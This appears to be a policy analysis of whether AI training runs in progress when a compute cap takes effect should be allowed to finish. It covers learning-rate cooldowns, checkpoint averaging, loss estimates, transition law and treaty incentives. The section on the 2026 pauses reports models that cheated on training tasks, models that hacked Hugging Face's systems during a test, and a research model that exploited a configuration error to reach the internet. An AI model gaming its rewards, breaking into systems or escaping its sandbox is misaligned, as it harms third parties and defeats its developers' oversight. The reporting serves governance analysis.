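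Dean and Larsen's plan, which limits the share of a company's computing that goes into more capable models, would disrupt the three runs less. If each run kept about 30% of its chips, Run A would finish in 99 days, Run B in 363 and Run C in 479. The plan slows training but sets no ceiling on any one model, so all three would still reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP and no completion clause is needed. But a government that wanted to prevent models of this size would only delay them, by about 11 months in Run C's case.

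### The AI Act's date for older models

The AI Act shows how an existing law treats work that began under the old rules. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while those whose models reached the market later had to comply from the start.

None of the three invented runs would have qualified for the extra two years if they had been under way on 2 August 2025, because eligibility depended on the model's release date. A run that was 80% complete had the same status as one that had not started. Run A would have finished on 1 September, 30 days after the cutoff, and its provider would have had to meet all the duties as soon as it released the model in the EU. A rival that had released an equally large model on 1 August would have had until 2027 to comply.

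This rule is easy to administer because a release is public, so regulators do not need a developer's training logs to date it. It also makes sense for a law that mostly regulates what providers do with their models. Run A's provider could still finish training and sell the model, so it lost only two years of lighter paperwork. Under a cap, the same rule would be much more severe, because a developer whose model was not yet on the market would lose the right to complete it.

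A rule based on release date can also encourage developers to release too early. Run A's developer might have put its unfinished checkpoint on the market on 1 August 2025 to try to get the extra time. The finished model might not have kept the earlier date, because the European Commission's guidelines treat later work as part of the same model only once the large pre-training run is over. But the developer would have far more to gain from trying this under a cap.

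Under the guidelines, providers whose models were on the market in time also do not have to retrain a model if they cannot correct something they did before the duties applied, but they must disclose and justify the omission. The Commission thus accepted that some completed work is not worth undoing. This exception applies to past faults in finished models and does not permit anyone to continue an unfinished run.

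The two American state laws offer even less guidance on unfinished runs. New York's RAISE Act covers developers that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model. The past tense appears to include runs that began before the Act takes effect, so starting early would not exempt a developer from the Act's duties.

### Why one transition rule will not be enough

Most of these proposals expect the cap to change, even though they treat it as taking effect only once. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Miotti and Wasil would have countries review their limit at least annually. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who think regulators should revise thresholds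 as often as every couple of months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can lower a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

Each reduction in the cap would catch a new set of unfinished runs. Suppose that a cap of 10^27 FLOP falls by a factor of three after a year, to about 3.3 × 10^26. A month before the change, a developer starts a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, planned to comply with the old cap. At the pace of the invented runs, it has used 6 × 10^26 FLOP when the new cap takes effect, which is already well over the new limit, and it needs another 15 days to finish.

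This developer has a better case than the developers of Runs A, B and C, who planned from the beginning to use more compute than a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow. Neither of the two full drafts distinguishes between the two situations. A legislature could reduce the problem by announcing each new limit at least as far in advance as a full run takes. At this pace, a run that used all of the old cap would take 50 days, or longer on a smaller cluster. But giving that much notice would prevent the legislature from responding quickly to a sudden advance in training methods. To be able to lower the cap at short notice, it needs a standing rule for unfinished runs that applies every time the limit changes.

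## What is lost when a run is stopped partway

When a run is stopped partway, the developer's loss depends mostly on what it can still do with the last checkpoint. That checkpoint usually lacks the final steps of training that would make the model worth using.

### The last checkpoint

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each parameter. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent corrections and one of their squares, which let it take steady steps despite noisy data. If each parameter and its two averages take 32 bits apiece, a checkpoint of a model with 5 trillion parameters needs about 60 terabytes, which is little for a cluster of this size. The developer also records how far the run has got through the data and the training schedule.

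With the parameters alone, it could still run the model or train it further, but the optimiser would first have to rebuild its averages.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to cheat on its tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). At the pace of the three invented runs, three days of training would use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2% of the planned total.

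Stopping a run therefore preserves the work, if the developer is allowed to keep the files. But a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training has had no post-training. It may also be worse at predicting text than one would expect from the compute used to train it, because of how developers schedule the learning rate.

### Two ways to schedule the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A high rate helps the model learn quickly, but it also makes the parameters jump around good values instead of settling on them. When the developer lowers the rate, they settle, and the loss falls. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

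For years, most developers of language models lowered the rate along a cosine curve. After a short warm-up,

learning rate = peak rate × ½ × (1 + cos(π × t / T)),

where t is the time since the start and T is the planned length of the run. In practice the curve usually ends at about 10% of the peak instead of zero. The developer must choose T in advance, and a run that stops early stops with the rate still too high. With a 10% floor, Run A would be at 19% of its peak rate on the cutoff date and Run B at 85%. A run that stopped on reaching the cap, a third of the way through, would be at 78%.

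*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) showed the effect on small models. At any given number of steps, a model whose cosine learning-rate schedule ended there was always better than models on longer schedules, although they had all seen the same amount of data.

The alternative is a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises to its peak, stays there for most of the run and falls only in a short final cooldown. The developer doesn't have to fix the run's length in advance, because it can start a cooldown from almost any checkpoint. It can also keep the checkpoint from before the cooldown and later resume training from it at the full rate. DeepSeek-V3 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 used this schedule, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish theirs, so outsiders can't tell how badly an abrupt stop would hurt their models.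 A developer using a cosine curve could also run a cooldown by abandoning the curve and lowering the rate quickly.

### How long a cooldown must be

Hägele and colleagues trained a model with 210 million parameters on a cosine schedule and on one that ends in a cooldown. With a cooldown over the last 20% of steps, the final loss almost exactly matched that of the best cosine run. They then varied the length of the cooldown on a model with 124 million parameters. The cooldown schedule overtook cosine when the cooldown took between 10% and 20% of the steps, and extending it beyond about 20% added little. Longer runs needed a smaller share. In a run of 200,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5%, nearly matched cosine.

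The result also held for a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Its average score on standard benchmarks was 46.26 with cosine and 46.23 with the best cooldown. The largest test, with 8 billion parameters, used only 12 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report on an Nvidia model, describes a cooldown over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens, again 20%.

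These shares give very different results for the invented runs, assuming that all three used a constant rate. If Run B began a cooldown on the cutoff date, day 40, it could spend ten days on it and reach the cap on day 50, so the cooldown would be exactly 20% of the shortened run. Run C has even more time to plan. Run A is already above the cap and could do no cooldown at all without permission. It would need about six days for a cooldown of 5% of the lengthened run, or all of its remaining 30 days for one of 20%. (Legislators could allow only this much, an option that belongs with the other limits on completion.)

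Run A's developer might instead return to its checkpoint from day 40 and cool that down within the cap. This would be legal only if regulators did not count the 80 days of training on the abandoned branch, and the developer would lose whatever the model had learned in that time.

A run that stops before the cooldown can also miss the highest-quality training text, which many developers save for that phase.

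### Averaging checkpoints instead

A developer may be able to get much of the benefit of a cooldown without further training by averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints from the same run. In the mean of four consecutive checkpoints, for example, the changes between the third and the fourth count for a quarter, because only the fourth contains them. Those between the second and the third count for a half, and those between the first and the second for three-quarters. Later changes therefore count for less, much as they would if the learning rate had been falling.

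Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, turned this into a general method and tested it on a model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active per token. They first trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained two copies, each on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. One copy had an ordinary cooldown. The other stayed at the constant rate, and they averaged its checkpoints. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across the benchmarks, and the best cooled-down model scored 62.67.

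Other results are less favourable. Averaging checkpoints helped Hägele and colleagues' 210-million-parameter model a great deal, but its loss stayed higher than after a real cooldown. *Nemotron 3 Super* compared the two methods over 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens and found no improvement from averaging. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), averaged checkpoints roughly matched a cooled-down model after both copies had trained on 250 billion more tokens. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports losses comparable to those of a cosine schedule without fixing the run's length in advance, but only for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

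Averaging checkpoints probably recovers most of what a cooldown would add, and might recover all of it. The evidence is a little weaker for a halted run, because Tian and colleagues gave both copies the extra high-quality data, which Run A's developer could not use after a stop. Averaging twelve checkpoints of a 5-trillion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^13 operations, fewer than one H100 can do in a second. A developer ordered to stop at once could still do it the same afternoon, unless the order also prohibited changes to the parameters.

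### How much worse the stopped model would be

The usual way to estimate the effect of less training is a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the model they trained:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase N only by reducing D, and vice versa.

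*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The estimates below use these values and the model assumed earlier for the invented runs, which has 5 trillion parameters and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. The last row is a smaller model that a developer might design for the cap from the start, also with 20 tokens per parameter.

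| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the runs, completed | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 3 × 10^27 | 1.8514 |
| Run A, stopped at once (80%) | 5 trillion | 80 trillion | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.8528 |
| Run B or C, stopped at the cap (33%) | 5 trillion | 33.3 trillion | 10^27 | 1.8592 |
| Run B, stopped at once (27%) | 5 trillion | 26.7 trillion | 8 × 10^26 | 1.8612 |
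| Smaller model, designed for the cap | 2.9 trillion | 57.7 trillion | 10^27 | 1.8588 |

A run that stops at the cap ends with a loss only 0.0004 higher than that of a model designed for the cap, and a well-sized model would need about 5% less compute to match it. Planning for too much compute therefore does little harm to the model's predictions, but it makes the model more expensive to use, because the cost of producing each token rises with the number of active parameters. The stopped model would cost about 1.7 times as much to run as the smaller model designed for the cap.

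Most of the disadvantage comes from the cap itself. Tripling the compute from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 lowers the loss by about 0.007, so the model gives the correct next token about 0.7% more probability on average. The drop is small compared with the total loss because almost all of that total is E, which no amount of training can remove. The part of the loss above E is 18% lower in the larger run.

Run A has already made about five-sixths of the improvement in loss between the cap and the full run, and its last 30 days would lower the loss by only 0.0013. If the run were stopped now, its developer would therefore lose little pre-training quality. For the same reason, stopping it would do little to prevent the kind of model the cap is meant to rule out.

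These figures assume that the formula holds far outside the range it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The invented model is about 300 times larger than the upper end of that range, with 200 times the data. The figures also depend on the constants. With the original constants, the gap between the same two models at the cap is 0.006 instead of 0.0004. If both models are resized to suit those constants, the gap is 0.0009.

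The formula also describes models whose learning rate fell on schedule, so the table's figures apply only if each stopped run gets a proper cooldown or an equally good substitute. Run B could complete a cooldown within the cap, but not if it had to stop at once. Run A could only average its checkpoints.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate all the way to zero in a cosine schedule improved the loss of small models, but the billion-parameter model scored slightly worse on benchmarks, at 45.88 instead of 46.26.

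Most importantly, the table covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning adds much of a current model's skill at coding, mathematics and long tasks, and Run A has no compute left under the cap for that or any other post-training. If its 120 days all went into pre-training, its developer has a very strong text predictor that it cannot turn into a good product. Run B still has 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer could use two days for a short cooldown and have almost eight days, or 16% of the cap, for post-training. A model with less pre-training could therefore end up more useful than Run A's, so the share of compute already used is a poor measure of the value of a developer's product.

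### Money, idle chips and time against rivals

Besides quality, the developer may lose money it has spent, the use of its chips, and time relative to its rivals. These losses can differ greatly in size, and adding them up can count the same loss twice.

At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, each hypothetical cluster of about 580,000 chips would cost roughly $28 million a day. By the cutoff date, Run A would have cost $3.3 billion, Run B $1.1 billion and Run C about $140 million. The developers would not lose all of this money, because it paid for checkpoints that still have some value. A developer that claimed both the full cost of training and the value of the missing model would overstate its loss. Stopping also saves the money not yet spent, about $830 million for Run A and $4 billion for Run C.

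After a run is stopped, a developer under a compute cap can still use its chips to serve customers or do smaller runs, or rent them out. The loss is the difference between what the chips would have earned in the large run and what they earn in their next-best use, plus the earnings lost while they are being switched over. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost $67 million. GPT-6 Astra's training run was somewhat larger than that, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and chips newer than the H100 cost more. A company that can afford such a run can bear this loss. Staff time is harder to price, but staff can also move to other work.

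Lost time matters only in relation to competitors. If a cap stops all developers on the same day, their ranking stays roughly the same. Run A's developer may gain, because it has the most heavily trained model and the others are no longer allowed to catch up by using more compute. It falls behind if rivals in another country are allowed to continue, or if rivals released a similar model shortly before the cutoff date.

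If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, a new run of 10^27 FLOP could match the planned model after about a year without breaking the cap. The stopped run's checkpoint would then be worth much less, even if the law changed and let its developer finish training it.

### What happened when developers paused in 2026

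OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training in 2026. Almost everything known about this comes from the two companies, which had reasons to appear careful and did not disclose how much compute was involved or how far along the runs were. Some interruptions halted training that was under way, while Anthropic's delay in November only postponed the start of training.

| Developer and time | What it interrupted | Length | Halt or later start |
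|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Halt |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | Halt of part of the training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Halt |
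| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Later start |

OpenAI's first pause came after its models, during a test in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which the company used to better isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. Smaller-scale training continued. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the compute for investigating the incident cost $4 million to $15 million, which doesn't include the cost of the pause.

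It is harder to tell from OpenAI's descriptions whether its largest run had begun before it was put on hold. The August post called it the company's "largest planned frontier RL run" and said it was still on hold, which suggests that it had not begun. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused the run and "restarted" it on 28 August. If the run was already under way, it is the best public example of a developer stopping a very large run and continuing it later; otherwise, OpenAI only started it late. The difference would matter a great deal under a completion allowance.

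Anthropic's summer pause in training was narrower than some reports implied. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes pausing "higher-risk RL environments", the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. A developer can evidently stop part of its training and continue the rest, although a cap on total compute would not give it that choice.

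OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Outside evaluators who had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year said they had not verified its fixes.

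These halts make it hard to argue that stopping is technically impossible. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models twice within a few months and resumed both times. Neither company has reported losing a model as a result. The evidence is weaker for pre-training, since none of these accounts clearly describes halting a large pre-training run. But runs routinely recover from chip failures, which suggests that halting pre-training would be possible too.

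Anthropic's delay in November doesn't show what is lost when a run is halted, because pre-training had not begun. The company moved pre-training of its next model to January to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended), not in response to an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it also moved staff to safety work, including people from its pre-training and reinforcement learning teams.

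It is uncertain how much even this six-week delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out. If so, the pause set Anthropic back much less than it seems to have.

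A permanent cap would be a much harder test than the 2026 pauses, when both companies chose what to interrupt and when to resume, and could expect to finish their models. A checkpoint loses little value in two weeks, and the chips soon return to the same work. Under a permanent cap, Run A's developer would have to abandon the rest of the run and might never be allowed to post-train the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies. The pauses do not show whether a regulator could verify that a reluctant developer had stopped.

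They also do not show whether stopping would be wise. Amodei describes his company's delay but still says that pausing AI development as a whole is "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI, his belief that developers can build it safely, and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first, but does not cite any technical difficulty in halting a run.

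## Whether a developer has a claim to finish

The developers of Runs A, B and C could make the following argument for permission to finish:

1. The run was lawful when it began.
2. The developer committed money and chips to it in reliance on the law at that time.
3. It was reasonable to rely on that law.
4. A cap should benefit everyone, but its cost falls on the few developers that happen to be partway through a run.
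5. The government should therefore let them finish or pay for their losses.

No compute cap is in force and training a very large model is legal, so the argument's starting point is sound. That protects a developer from punishment for training it did before the cutoff date, but it doesn't entitle the developer to continue afterwards, just as driving at a legal speed yesterday doesn't entitle someone to drive at that speed after the limit is lowered. Any entitlement to finish the run has to come from the rest of the argument.

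### Reliance on the old law

A cap on future training also reduces the value of training that a developer has already paid for, but almost every new economic law reduces the value of something people already own. In *Legal Transitions*, Graetz (1977) concluded that neither fairness nor efficiency requires exemptions for investments made before a tax change, and he restated his reasons in *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985). He considers it circular to argue for an exemption on the grounds that people relied on the old law. Developers would correctly expect an exemption for runs in progress if governments always granted one, and none if governments never did, so their expectations cannot show which policy is right. Deciding that requires an independent view of what people should be entitled to expect.

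*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) extends the argument to government policy in general. Investors already bear the risk that customers lose interest or that a rival invents something better, and Kaplow sees legal change as a similar risk. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) illustrates this with floods. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on land that floods, because they keep the gains in dry years and pass on the losses in wet ones. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow 1992) uses a formal model and finds compensation, exemptions and gradual introduction all inefficient for this reason. By the same reasoning, a developer that could count on an exemption would have too little incentive to consider whether a cap was coming.

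His reasoning assumes that the new law is good. If a cap were a mistake, exemptions would reduce the damage, so a developer that thinks the cap is foolish has no reason to accept his conclusion.

Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, defends the older view that people may fairly rely on existing law. He objects that Graetz and Kaplow treat a change in the law like a change in the facts, such as a shift in the market. The objection has some force here because legislators choose both the cap and its date, and they can find out who is partway through a run.

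Even the older view gives developers only modest support. Its defenders thought relief most appropriate when a government repealed a rule that had encouraged people to act, such as the tax exemption that leads Americans to buy municipal bonds. No law has encouraged anyone to train above 10^27 FLOP. A developer whose run exceeds a newly lowered cap could at least say that it had followed official instructions, but the developers of the three invented runs only did something that no rule yet prohibited.

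Developers might also argue that a government will discourage investment in AI if it stops lawful runs. Shavell (2008) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that a company that meets a safety standard usually doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it tends to do more of a risky activity than is good for society. If the standards are justified, discouraging some investment is an improvement.

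### Whether developers should have expected a cap

Reliance is also less reasonable when the law is visibly about to change. Fisch (1997), in *Retroactivity and Legal Change*, would disfavour retroactive rules where the law is settled and accept them more readily where regulation is in flux. Logue (2003), in *Legal Transitions, Rational Expectations, and Legal Progress*, thinks retroactivity makes most sense when sophisticated parties can predict where the law is going. AI companies are sophisticated, and they have heard proposals to stop or limit large training runs since at least March 2023. Scher and colleagues recount that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. By the end of November 2026, the head of Anthropic was outlining legislation to slow training. A company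 that starts a run in December 2026 can't plausibly be surprised by the idea of a cap.

A developer could still be surprised by the size of the cap and the date it takes effect. The proposed caps differ widely, and because President Trump opposes a slowdown, the developer might reasonably have thought a federal cap unlikely within the next 150 days.

But a developer that thinks a cap unlikely has still accepted some risk of one. Suppose it put the chance of a cap without exemptions at 5% a year, spread evenly. The chance of one arriving during a 150-day run is then about 2%. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a complete run costs about $4.2 billion, and on average the developer would have spent half of that when the cap arrived. The expected loss is $43 million, or 1% of the cost of the run. (This ignores lost profits, which would raise the loss, and the value of the checkpoint, which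 would lower it.) Few developers would cancel a run over that amount, so most would have made the same decision had they fully considered the risk. At 50% a year, the expected loss would be about $430 million, and a careful developer might well choose a smaller or shorter run.

Zoning law offers a practical way to decide when reasonable reliance ends. A Massachusetts statute that Shavell quotes protects buildings and uses already lawfully under way, as well as permits issued before the first public notice of a hearing on the new rule. Someone who gets a permit after that notice knows that the rule may change. For a compute cap, the equivalent cutoff would be the date a government published a specific proposal.

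Erben and colleagues advise avoiding surprises in mid-development, which supports advance notice more than a right to finish. The guidance they have in mind could be non-binding projections of future thresholds, and a developer that started a run after seeing one would have little to complain about. They also make an exception for emergencies, which a government would surely invoke if it imposed a cap out of fear of the next generation of models.

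### Whether the loss falls on a few

Graetz thinks the size of a loss matters more than whether the new rule counts as retroactive. He would measure the loss by how much less the investment would have been worth at the start if the investor had foreseen the change. Someone who loses a tax benefit in the 25th year of a 30-year bond has a weak claim, because they have already received most of the benefit. By this measure, developers have a stronger claim than many taxpayers, because a training run earns almost nothing until there is a model to use, so a cap can remove most of the expected return.

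A compute cap would also hurt firms that have no run in progress. Hasen describes an example from Graetz about a tax break for buyers of machinery. If Congress repeals it, existing buyers may get an exemption, but nobody suggests one for manufacturers who built factories to meet the extra demand. Similarly, a cap would hurt chip suppliers, and a developer that had built a data centre for a run due to start the following week might lose more than Run C's developer, which has barely begun training. An exemption for runs in progress would help neither the suppliers nor the developer still waiting to start.

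Some companies would gain from the cap. A developer that completed a model of 3 × 10^27 FLOP the day before it took effect would own a model that rivals could no longer lawfully match. Kaplow argues that anyone who wants to compensate the losers from a legal change should be equally ready to tax the winners, though developers who ask for compensation rarely have such a tax in mind.

It also matters who can absorb the loss. Kaplow stresses that large companies with many shareholders can bear most policy risks without special help, since each shareholder loses only a little. That describes some frontier developers, but a start-up with most of its money in one run is much more exposed and probably couldn't buy insurance. Shavell (2024), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because the losses are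 correlated. A cap, for example, would produce claims from every insured developer on the same day. In 2008 he thought that private insurance made financial relief unnecessary. He now concludes that legislators should generally soften legal change by setting a regulatory standard somewhat weaker than would otherwise be efficient. That would support a higher cap for everyone at least as much as it would support an exemption for runs in progress.

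### What past spending changes

Run A's developer might say that stopping would waste the billions it has already spent. That is the sunk-cost fallacy, since the money is gone whether or not the run continues. Past spending does matter in another way, though, because it has reduced the cost of getting a finished model. The decision should depend on the following sum:

net benefit of finishing = value of the finished model − value of the checkpoint if training stops − remaining cost − expected extra harm.

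Suppose, for illustration, that finishing any of the runs would add $3 billion in value over stopping, before counting costs or harm. The figure for Run A could be lower because its checkpoint is already worth more.

| | Already spent | Cost to finish | Net benefit before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | $3.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Run B | $1.1 billion | $3.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
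| Run C | $0.1 billion | $4.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| A new run | 0 | $4.2 billion | −$1.2 billion |

Finishing Run A is worthwhile on these numbers, although starting the same run today would not be. Run C is hardly different from a new run.

Shavell uses similar reasoning to explain when exemptions are efficient. In one of his examples, a company already has a safety device that keeps the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7%. A new device would cost $20,000 and reduce the risk to 5%, which saves only $14,000 in expected harm, so the company should keep the old one. If the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4%, the saving is $27,000 and the company should replace the old device. A new company has no device, so the whole reduction in risk counts for it, and it should install the better one from the start.

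This fits a training run only in part. The old device already achieves some of what the new one would, but a half-trained model achieves none of what a cap is meant to achieve. Shavell recognises that where no earlier standard applied, the case for an exemption has to rest on the cost of switching. That cost is lower if the company can use its old equipment for something else, as developers can with their chips.

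South Korea made a decision of this kind in 2017. President Moon Jae-in wanted to phase out nuclear power, but two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already about 29% complete, on a measure that included design, procurement and construction. The state-owned operator had spent about 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.4 billion) of a budget of 8.6 trillion. The government suspended construction for three months and asked a panel of citizens to deliberate. Support for resuming construction rose from 36.6% of the panel at the start to 59.5% in the final vote of 471 participants, with 40.5% in favour of cancelling the reactors. The government let construction resume.

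The 1.6 trillion won already spent was no reason to continue, but it had reduced the remaining cost of the reactors to about 7 trillion. Cancelling would have cost about another 1 trillion in payments to contractors, so finishing would cost only about 6 trillion more than stopping. A citizen could therefore favour finishing these reactors while opposing identical new ones. Many apparently did, since 53.2% of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government cancelled plans for six other reactors whose construction had not begun.

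Run B, at 27%, is about as far along as the reactors were. But South Korea already operated a reactor of the same design and had some idea of its risks, while nobody can be sure what a model of unprecedented size will do. The panel also did not decide that the operator had a right to finish. The government treated completion as a public choice that could have gone either way.

### The danger of the finished model

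If legislators impose a cap because they think models above it may be dangerous, a developer allowed to finish a run above the cap will create the kind of model they wanted to prevent. Kaplow distinguishes losses that are a side effect of a reform from those that are its purpose. It would make no sense, for example, to compensate rich people for a tax designed to redistribute their money. The loss of the finished model is likewise the purpose of such a cap.

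Zoning law similarly distinguishes between aesthetic rules and safety rules. Shavell notes that towns usually let existing buildings stay closer to the road than new rules allow, because moving them is expensive and the benefit is mostly aesthetic. Health and safety rules often do apply to existing property. One New York court required the operator of a working sand pit to comply with new rules on fencing and slopes before it could continue digging.

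Scher and colleagues propose a low cap partly because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They also report that many experts see about a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction. That figure doesn't describe any single model, but even a much smaller risk can outweigh the benefit of finishing a run. For Run A, an added 0.22% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion would cancel the $2.2 billion net benefit of finishing.

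How much danger finishing Run A would add depends on what other models exist. If frontier compute has kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates, models larger than Run A's may soon be in use. If the cap left them in service, stopping Run A would prevent much less harm than if its model were going to be the largest in the world. A government that stopped the run would also have to control what the developer did with the checkpoint, whose pre-training quality is already close to the finished model's.

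### Persuading states to sign

An international cap works only if the important states join, and a state whose developers are in the middle of a run may refuse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They consider both countries essential to an agreement and accept that it would have to accommodate each country's strategic interests. Graetz makes the same point about domestic politics, where a good law sometimes cannot pass without relief for those who would lose heavily. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato, whom Hasen cites, argue that a requirement to exempt existing investments also helps Congress resist groups that lobby to keep the old law.

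Letting runs finish could be worth some added risk if it made states more likely to agree to a treaty. Suppose that a treaty that stopped the runs would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and that exempting them would raise the chance of agreement from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that the runs would finish anyway if the states reached no agreement. Without the exemption, the expected reduction is 2.5 points. With it, the expected reduction would be larger as long as the finished models added less than about 0.8 points of risk. If the exemption raised the chance of agreement only to 52%, the limit would be about 0.2 points. These inputs are invented, and a government has an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance to sign. Other concessions might raise the chance of agreement as much with less risk. Scher and colleagues mention security benefits and access to AI infrastructure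 for permitted uses.

States would also compare their positions with their rivals'. Suppose Run A is in one country and Run C in another, and the cap still permits training up to 10^27 FLOP.

| Rule | Run A ends at | Run C ends at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A stops at once, Run C at the cap | 2.4 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.4 |
| Only Run A may finish | 3 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 3 |
| Both may finish | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 | 1 |

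A strict stop would preserve most of the lead held by the country with Run A, so the country with Run C might be the one that refuses to sign. Letting both runs finish would eventually make the two countries equal, although the country with Run A would have its model 115 days earlier. But a country with no run in progress would have reason to object, because it could train only up to 10^27 FLOP, a third of what the other two had used. A promise to retire the exempted models later would reassure it only if it believed the other two would give up models they had come to depend on.

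### Paying developers instead

A government could compensate developers instead of letting them finish, which would deal with the unfairness of the loss without creating the model. Repaying the three developers' training costs so far would take about $4.6 billion, less whatever their checkpoints are still worth. Covering the profits they had hoped for could cost much more, and nobody could calculate that amount reliably. Kaplow's objection about floods still applies, because a developer that expects full repayment has little reason to avoid spending money on a run that a cap may stop. Partial repayment would leave the developer with some of the risk.

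The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer would have a strong claim if officials seized its checkpoint and gave it to a public laboratory. An order to stop training would instead let the developer keep its property but limit what it could do with it. Courts would probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic impact on the owner, its investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The developer could still use its chips for other work, and years of public debate about caps would weaken its argument that it didn't expect one.

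Two other Supreme Court decisions favour the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it generally required payment when a regulation destroys all the economic value of land, but added that owners of other kinds of property should be aware that new rules might make their property worthless. American developers therefore probably have no constitutional right to payment for a stopped run, although no court has considered a compute cap. Congress could still pay them, perhaps to win support for the law.

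### How the answer depends on the purpose of the cap

If a cap exists to prevent a catastrophe, developers have no good claim to finish their runs. They may have a fair claim to some compensation, especially if the cap came without warning. A government might still let runs finish to secure a treaty, but that would be a concession to a state with bargaining power and would not entitle developers elsewhere to the same treatment.

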